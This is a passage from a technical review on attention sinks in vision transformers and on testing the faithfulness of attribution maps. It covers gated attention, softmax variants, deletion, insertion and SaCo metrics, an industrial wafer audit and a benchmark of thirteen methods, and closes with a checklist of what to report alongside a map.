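| Pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 54.9 | 52.7 | 43 |
| Gates, pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 60.6 | 61.0 | 51 |

Gates removed the null sinks but multiplied the broadcast sinks. About half of the new sinks are on the class token, where a heatmap doesn't show them, but the number on patches also rose from 0.11 to 1.86 per image. Gates alone could therefore make heatmaps worse. Together with its penalty, the pathway removed all patch sinks but lowered accuracy by more than five points. Combining it with gates restored the accuracy but left five times as many patch sinks as in the baseline.

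Each row comes from a single training run, stopped halfway through its schedule. The two versions with the penalty also started with a much larger scale on their attention updates, so the penalty and the pathway aren't the only differences. The loss of null sinks shows up only under a lenient count, because the baseline has almost none under a strict one, but the rise in broadcast sinks appears under both.

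The effect on segmentation is less certain. Gates lowered the VOC score slightly in the table, but raised it from 43.8% to 48.0% in a separate set of full-length runs with three random seeds. The two experiments trained their segmentation probes differently.

Language models respond differently to gates. Su and colleagues describe an experiment in which gates cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Production models such as Qwen3-Next now use this design. The difference may arise because the first token of a text mostly serves as a null sink.

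When a gate closes, the head adds nothing, but its attention weights still sum to one and count fully in an average over heads. An attention map of a gated model should therefore weight each head by the length of its gated output. The map also omits the global pathway, although one could plot the weights $\pi_j$ beside it.

### Softmax variants that allow zero attention

A head can also do nothing if its attention weights don't have to sum to one. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) tests the effect of this rule with a toy task in which the model has to act only at a trigger token. The paper proves that a softmax model with low error must attend strongly to a sink from every position except the trigger. In a trained one-layer model, nearly all the attention from those positions went to the first token. With only the attention function changed, the model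 solved the task about as well and gave the first token almost no attention.

The smallest change adds a constant to the denominator. With $s_{ij}$ for the attention score before the softmax,

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{b + \sum_l e^{s_{il}}} .$$

*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) credits the version with $b = 1$ to Miller (2023). OpenAI's GPT-OSS language models use a learned constant for each head, which acts like an invisible token with a value of zero. With $b = 1$ and 197 tokens, a head's total attention falls to 1% when every score is about −9.9. An ordinary sink must score higher than the other tokens by the same amount to receive 99% of the attention. Training therefore still favours large gaps in the scores, but no patch has to become the sink.

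Clipped softmax, by Bondarenko and colleagues, stretches the weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$A'_{ij} = \mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma) A_{ij} + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \gamma \le 0,\; \zeta \ge 1.$$

With $\gamma = -0.01$ and $\zeta = 1$, every weight below about 1% becomes zero. An even spread over 197 tokens gives each about 0.5%, so a head can output zero by attending to all tokens equally. In a ViT-S/16, raising only $\zeta$, which allows weights of exactly one, reduced the largest activations only slightly, from 426 to between 377 and 420. A negative $\gamma$, which allows weights of exactly zero, reduced them more, without lowering accuracy.

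ReLU attention removes the normalisation completely. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of tokens. *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers* (2023) found that this approaches or matches softmax's accuracy in small to large models, and that the division is important for that result. *Softpick* (2025) applies a rectified softmax to language models, where heads that attend to the first token under softmax either switch off or respond only to particular words.

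Sigmoid attention computes each weight independently of the others, which removes the pressure for every token to give a high weight to the same patch. Tokens can still do so, however, so Su and colleagues go too far in concluding that sigmoid attention makes sinks impossible by construction.

According to Su and colleagues, gates and modified softmax functions require training the model from scratch. They add that a modified softmax can spread attention too evenly for tasks that need sharp focus, and may not work with the software that speeds up attention. Most of the evidence that modified softmax functions reduce sinks comes from language models.

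A row's total now matters for a heatmap, because a head that gives the patches 1% in total should count for less than one that gives them 90%. Rescaling each head to 100% before averaging would discard that difference, so the raw weights should be added before any rescaling.

### Better features or more faithful maps

Most of these studies evaluate patch features or compare maps with object outlines. Neither kind of test shows whether a map identifies the regions that influenced the prediction.

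| Change | Patch features | Map compared with objects | Map tested by removing regions | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, surgery, fine-tuning | Improved | Improved in DINOv2 | No | Not measured |
| CaiT | – | Examples only | No | Slightly higher |
| LaSt-ViT | Improved | Improved | No | Same or higher |
| Gates, pathway and penalty | Slightly improved | – | No | About the same |

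The first two kinds of evidence can disagree. In DINOv2-L, trained registers raised object discovery from 60.1% to 65.6% but lowered the overlap of the attention map from 55.2% to 52.0%. A model's features can separate objects well even when its class token attends elsewhere.

Shi and colleagues ran a masking probe on an ordinary vision transformer but did not repeat it on LaSt-ViT, where it would be a suitable removal test. If LaSt-ViT's high-scoring patches now hold the evidence for the label, masking them in the input should lower accuracy sharply.

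## How to test an attribution map

A faithfulness test changes part of an image, runs the model again and compares the change in output with the map's scores. It needs no object outlines, and one setup serves most of the tests:

1. Pick a few hundred images at random before looking at any maps, and fix the class to explain, usually the predicted one.
2. Compute the map for each image, and make a random map on the same patch grid.
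3. Delete patches in the order of their scores, then insert them in the same order, and record the class probability at every step.
4. Delete groups of patches one group at a time, and compare the effects with the scores.
5. Compute the map again for a second class and for slightly altered copies of the image.
6. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with another way of filling the deleted patches.

### Deletion and insertion

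A deletion curve shows how the class probability falls as one removes patches from the highest score to the lowest. With $N$ patches and $p_k$ for the probability after $k$ removals, the deletion score is the average height of the curve:

$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N} p_k .$$

A lower deletion score is better, because the probability should fall early if the top patches matter most. In an invented example, an image has only a sink patch S, an object patch O and a background patch B. A collapsed map ranks them S, O, B, and a second map ranks them O, S, B.

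| Order of deletion | Full image | One patch removed | Two removed | All removed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, O, B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| O, S, B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.395 |

The second map is more faithful by this test. The scores differ only because of the first step, where removing S lowers the probability by 0.02 and removing O lowers it by 0.60. The test uses only the ranking, so a map that gives S 90% of the weight gets the same score as one that ranks S just ahead of O.

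Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the highest-scoring patches first, so a higher score is better. It produces the same images as deleting the lowest-scoring patches first, if both use the same fill. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) deletes patches in both orders and reports the gap between the two averages. On ImageNet, the gap was 0.27 for attention rollout and between 0.34 and 0.38 for three methods that use gradients or relevance.

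Papers differ in what they call these tests and in whether a higher score is better. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the name "pixel deletion" for a test that removes the least relevant pixels first and stops at 90%, so a higher score is better. Comparing that score directly with an ordinary deletion score, where lower is better, would reverse the conclusion.

### Agreement between scores and effects

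Cumulative deletion mixes the effects of different patches, because it removes the lowest-ranked patches only after all the others. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph for which the probability had dropped by more than 0.9 once 30% of the pixels were deleted, whether the order came from a good map or a random one, so the remaining 70% of the curve could show little difference between the maps.

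Their alternative, SaCo, deletes each group of pixels on its own. It sorts the pixels by score and cuts them into $K$ equal groups, usually ten. Let $s_i$ be the total score of group $i$, counted from the top, and $e_i$ the drop in class probability when only that group is missing. Then

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}, \qquad \sigma_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e_i \ge e_j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

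Each pair of groups in the right order adds its difference in score to the total, and each pair in the wrong order subtracts it. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and a random map should score about 0.

In the three-patch example, suppose that removing B alone lowers the probability by 0.01. The collapsed map gives S 62.5%, O 25% and B 12.5%. S and O are in the wrong order, so their difference of 37.5 is subtracted. The other two pairs are in the right order and add 50 and 12.5, so $F$ is 25/100, or 0.25. If the sink's value vector were 0.3 times the usual length, value weighting would give S 33%, O 44% and B 22%. All three pairs would then be in the right order, and $F$ would be 1.

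SaCo ignores how much the effects differ, so a small change in one effect can change the score a lot. If removing B lowered the probability by 0.03 instead of 0.01, the pair S and B would change sign, and the collapsed map's score would drop from 0.25 to −0.75. Deleting groups separately can also miss redundant evidence. If a bird's head and its tail are each enough for the label, deleting only one of them has little effect.

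Wu and colleagues averaged SaCo over three supervised models on ImageNet:

| Attention map | Without gradients | With gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| All layers | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Gradients help more than combining layers does, but the number of groups can change how methods rank. Chefer and colleagues' relevance method beat the competing method ATTCAT by 0.39 to 0.36 with ten groups but lost by 0.29 to 0.36 with twenty.

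### Random maps

A deletion score means little without a baseline. If a model initially gives the class a probability of only 0.3, almost any map will get a low score. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) therefore subtracts the score of a random map on the same image. As an alternative, it divides the score by the model's original confidence, but the two corrections give conflicting results. In its pruned networks, distillation raised the insertion gain over random maps, while insertion divided by confidence fell below that of the unpruned network. The gain over random maps is easier to interpret because it is zero for a map with no information.

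The random map should have the same resolution as the map under test. A 16 × 16 patch has 256 pixels, so deleting a random 1% of an image's pixels leaves only about 8% of the patches untouched ($0.99^{256} = 0.076$). Deleting 1% with a patch map affects only two patches. A random order of single pixels can therefore look deceptively strong.

A map with a fixed bright centre, described earlier, is a useful second baseline. Erel and colleagues ranked patches by the attention of the token in the middle of the image instead of the class token's. In all four models they tested, masking the top patches in this ranking lowered accuracy at least as fast as masking the class token's top patches. The class token's map therefore had no advantage on this test over the map from an arbitrary central patch.

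### Class sensitivity and stability

The measure of class sensitivity described earlier, $(1-\rho)/2$, uses the rank correlation $\rho$ between the maps for the predicted class and its strongest competitor. If a picture contains a cat and another labelled object, a further test is to delete patches, starting with those the "cat" map ranks highest, and record the raw scores for both classes. The "cat" score should fall first. Raw scores avoid the problem that probabilities caused with the kite photograph.

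Stability is the similarity between the maps of an image and of slightly altered copies. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* averages the cosine similarity over five copies,

$$\mathrm{Stability} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \frac{h(x)\cdot h(x_k')}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(x_k')\rVert},$$

where $h(x)$ is the map of image $x$. Another common measure, Max-Sensitivity, takes the largest change in the map instead, so lower is better.

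The image copies in the audit include rotations of up to 15 degrees and shifts of three pixels. The formula penalizes a map that correctly follows a rotated defect but gives a perfect score to a blob that stays in place. The test should rotate the map back before comparing, or alter the image only with faint noise. Even with these changes, a collapsed map can still score well for stability.

### What fills the hole

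A model rarely sees black squares during training, so its response to a masked image may reflect the squares as much as the missing content. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels pushed predictions towards unrelated classes. It also affected LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs for many masked copies of an image, and made its maps indistinguishable from random ones. Dropping the tokens for the masked regions from a vision transformer instead greatly reduced the problem.

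Other remedies still replace pixels but choose the replacement values more carefully. ROAD, a test included in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds noise. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) proposes a score based on single deletions, which keeps the altered images within the model's domain. In its ranking of 23 methods, the sign of the attribution values mattered more than people had assumed, so taking absolute values before a test can discard useful information.

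*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) averages its scores over black, grey and blurred fills. This is better than using one fill, but an average can hide a ranking that changes with the fill, so the score for each fill should be published too.

### The industrial audit

Such a reversal occurred in the May 2026 audit. Its main test used 64-pixel-wide images of silicon wafer maps with nine classes of defect pattern. The team trained a ViT-Tiny with 4-pixel patches, a Swin-Tiny and two convolutional networks three times each. They explained the ViT with rollout and the others with Grad-CAM, then measured deletion on 594 images per network. Black is a natural fill for these images because it is their background value.

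Over the three runs, the deletion score was 0.211 for the ViT and between 0.432 and 0.525 for the others. The next table gives one run of each network, with 198 images. The last column gives the score of a RISE map of the same network.

| Network and map | Black fill | Random pixel order, black fill | Blurred fill | RISE map, black fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
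| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

With a black fill, rollout does far better than a random order, and Grad-CAM on the two convolutional networks does about as well as random. With a blurred fill, the ViT falls from first place to third. The paper suggests that blurring a compact defect leaves enough of it for the network to recognise, which would penalise a map that locates the defect precisely. This explanation is plausible, but it means the size of rollout's lead depends on the fill.

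The comparison with random order is also weaker evidence against Grad-CAM than it appears. Deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order removes one large blob at a time, while random order scatters the missing pixels across the image. Deleting random blobs of the same size would be a fairer baseline.

The ViT alone doesn't explain rollout's advantage, since Grad-CAM on the same ViT scored 0.492, close to random, and the class token's last-layer attention scored 0.367 over three runs. Easier images don't explain it either, because the ranking was the same on the 140 images that all four networks classified correctly.

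RISE did best on every network, but it has an advantage in the deletion test because it builds its map from the same kind of partly blacked-out images that the test uses.

### Pixels, tokens and attention

Deleting a patch's pixels, deleting its token and deleting the attention to it are three different interventions. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) discards one token at a time instead of masking pixels. Deleting tokens halfway through the network can also remove sinks that the network depends on, as the tests on SigLIP 2 showed.

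This choice can reverse the result of the invented example. Suppose that removing the token of S halfway through the network lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.25, because the network depends on its sink. Suppose also that removing the token of O lowers it to 0.30, and removing both lowers it to 0.12. The collapsed map's order S, O, B then has a mean of 0.34, and the order O, S, B has a mean of 0.36. The collapsed map now scores better, although the pixels at S are as irrelevant as before.

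A map intended to show which parts of the photograph supported the label needs the pixel or input-token test.

### Outlines and gaze

In a second part of the audit, the networks classified photographs of industrial products as defective or not. The ViT's rollout map overlapped best with the outlined defects (0.244, compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM on the other networks) but had the worst deletion score (0.770, compared with 0.413 to 0.671). A map can therefore highlight the defect without correctly ranking the pixels by how much the model relies on them.

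The deletion scores may be misleading here because a black square on a product may itself look like a defect. The probability of "defective" might then not fall when the real defect is covered. This might explain why even RISE scored between 0.656 and 0.938. The paper gives other possible reasons, including differences in pretraining. Its random baseline covers only the wafers.

Agreement with human gaze can mislead in the same way. Ayyar and colleagues compared seven methods on photographs of Mexican buildings, and AttnLRP's maps were the least similar to gaze, scoring 0.551 compared with 0.647 for rollout. Yet AttnLRP scored 0.90 on their faithfulness test that deletes in both orders, close to the best score of 0.92. It also had the lowest insertion score, so the faithfulness tests gave conflicting results too.

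Shi and colleagues masked the highest-scoring patches and found that the classifier did not need them, which is a reason to expect such gaps in vision transformers.

### The benchmark of thirteen methods

The largest controlled comparison is *Does Explainability Transfer?*, from August 2026. It applies 13 methods to eight networks, including the convolutional ResNet-50, an ordinary ViT-B/16, hierarchical transformers, and two networks with linear attention, which replaces the softmax. All are tested on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. Rollout and AttnLRP ran only on ViT-B/16. The table shows a selection of the ViT-B/16 results.

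| Method on ViT-B/16 | Brightest point in object's box | Share of map on object | Max-Sensitivity | Faithfulness Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | – | 0.090 | −0.120 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | – | 0.926 | −0.025 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.939 | 0.013 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 | 17.176 | 0.015 |
| RISE | 0.73 | – | 0.186 | 0.089 |
| LIME | 0.87 | – | 1.677 | −0.051 |
| Random point or map | 0.61 | 0.18 | – | – |

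Rollout is the most stable method but among the worst at locating the object. Its brightest point falls inside the object's bounding box hardly more often than a random point would, and random points often land inside because the boxes are large. Englebert and colleagues reported 13% for rollout, but their test left out the largest boxes.

The rankings of attribution methods differed substantially between networks. The rank correlation between two networks averaged 0.35, and it was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and the larger linear-attention model. Grad-CAM's brightest point was inside the box for 98% of images on ResNet-50 but only 55% on the larger linear-attention model, which is below chance.

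The benchmark could not rank the methods by faithfulness. Its main measure, Faithfulness Correlation, changes random sets of pixels and correlates each set's total attribution with the change in output. The methods' average correlations all lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while those for single images varied with a standard deviation of about 0.23. The differences between methods were not statistically significant ($p = 0.57$). Each set had 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and the benchmark used only 20 sets per image, so the changes in output may have been too small and too few to measure. The second measure, Faithfulness Estimate, separated the methods somewhat better, but not significantly after correction for multiple tests.

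### Where the rankings disagree

Results for Grad-CAM conflict the most. The benchmark's team describes it as a strong default that takes little compute for locating objects in most vision transformers. But in Schinagl and colleagues' tests on a ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM had the worst deletion score of the methods compared, 0.286, while LeGrad scored 0.167 and input sampling 0.142. Wu and colleagues measured a SaCo of 0.11 for Grad-CAM, below even last-layer attention. Much of the conflict disappears once one separates locating the object from explaining the prediction. Some of it may also arise because different calculations share the name Grad-CAM. When the benchmark's team reimplemented Grad-CAM for ViT-B/16 with a nominally similar setup, its average Max-Sensitivity was 0.27 instead of 1.94.

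Rollout ranked first in the wafer audit and last in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, but these results conflict less than they seem to, because the audit compared it with Grad-CAM and last-layer attention, not with gradient-weighted attention. Wu and colleagues also rank rollout above Grad-CAM and last-layer attention and below the gradient-weighted versions. The order from worst to best is therefore fairly consistent across supervised models of ordinary size: last-layer attention, rollout, then gradient-weighted attention. As noted earlier, this order did not hold for one ViT-Large.

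These comparisons leave out the models with the worst sinks. The benchmark lists self-supervised models such as DINOv2 as future work, and neither it nor the audit tests a network with registers. Good results for rollout on a ViT-Tiny trained on wafers are not evidence that it works on DINOv2-g.

A good score also becomes weaker evidence once a method is designed to achieve it. Schinagl and colleagues train a separate network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores, and acknowledge that these scores are only proxies for quality. The network uses DINOv3 features, so the sharp object outlines in its maps could come from DINOv3 rather than from the classifier it explains. In an extreme case, *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised attributions for DeiT-Small's output without constraints, and the result could produce the target class from an all-black image 99.5% of the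 time. Adding a constraint lowered this to 0.1%. Methods that optimise a test score should therefore also be checked with a different test.

### What to publish with a map

None of these tests can measure how much attention the map leaves out. Deletion depends only on how the patches are ranked, and multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change SaCo. The shares of attention on the special tokens therefore have to appear beside the map.

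| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact checkpoint, patch width, number of registers and whether they were there during training |
| Class | The class explained, its probability and whether it is correct |
| Method and layers | The formula or code version, and every layer used |
| Heads | Averaged, weighted or selected, and how; whether negative values were dropped |
| Special tokens | Which ones the map leaves out, and whether before or after multiplying layers |
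| Share of weight dropped | Percentages on the class token and registers, for the image shown |
| Display | Enlargement method, and a colour bar with the original percentages |
| Deletion and insertion | Order, fill, step size, number of images and the gain over a random map of equal resolution |
| SaCo | The value and the number of groups |
| Class sensitivity and stability | The second class, the changes made to the image and whether the maps were realigned |
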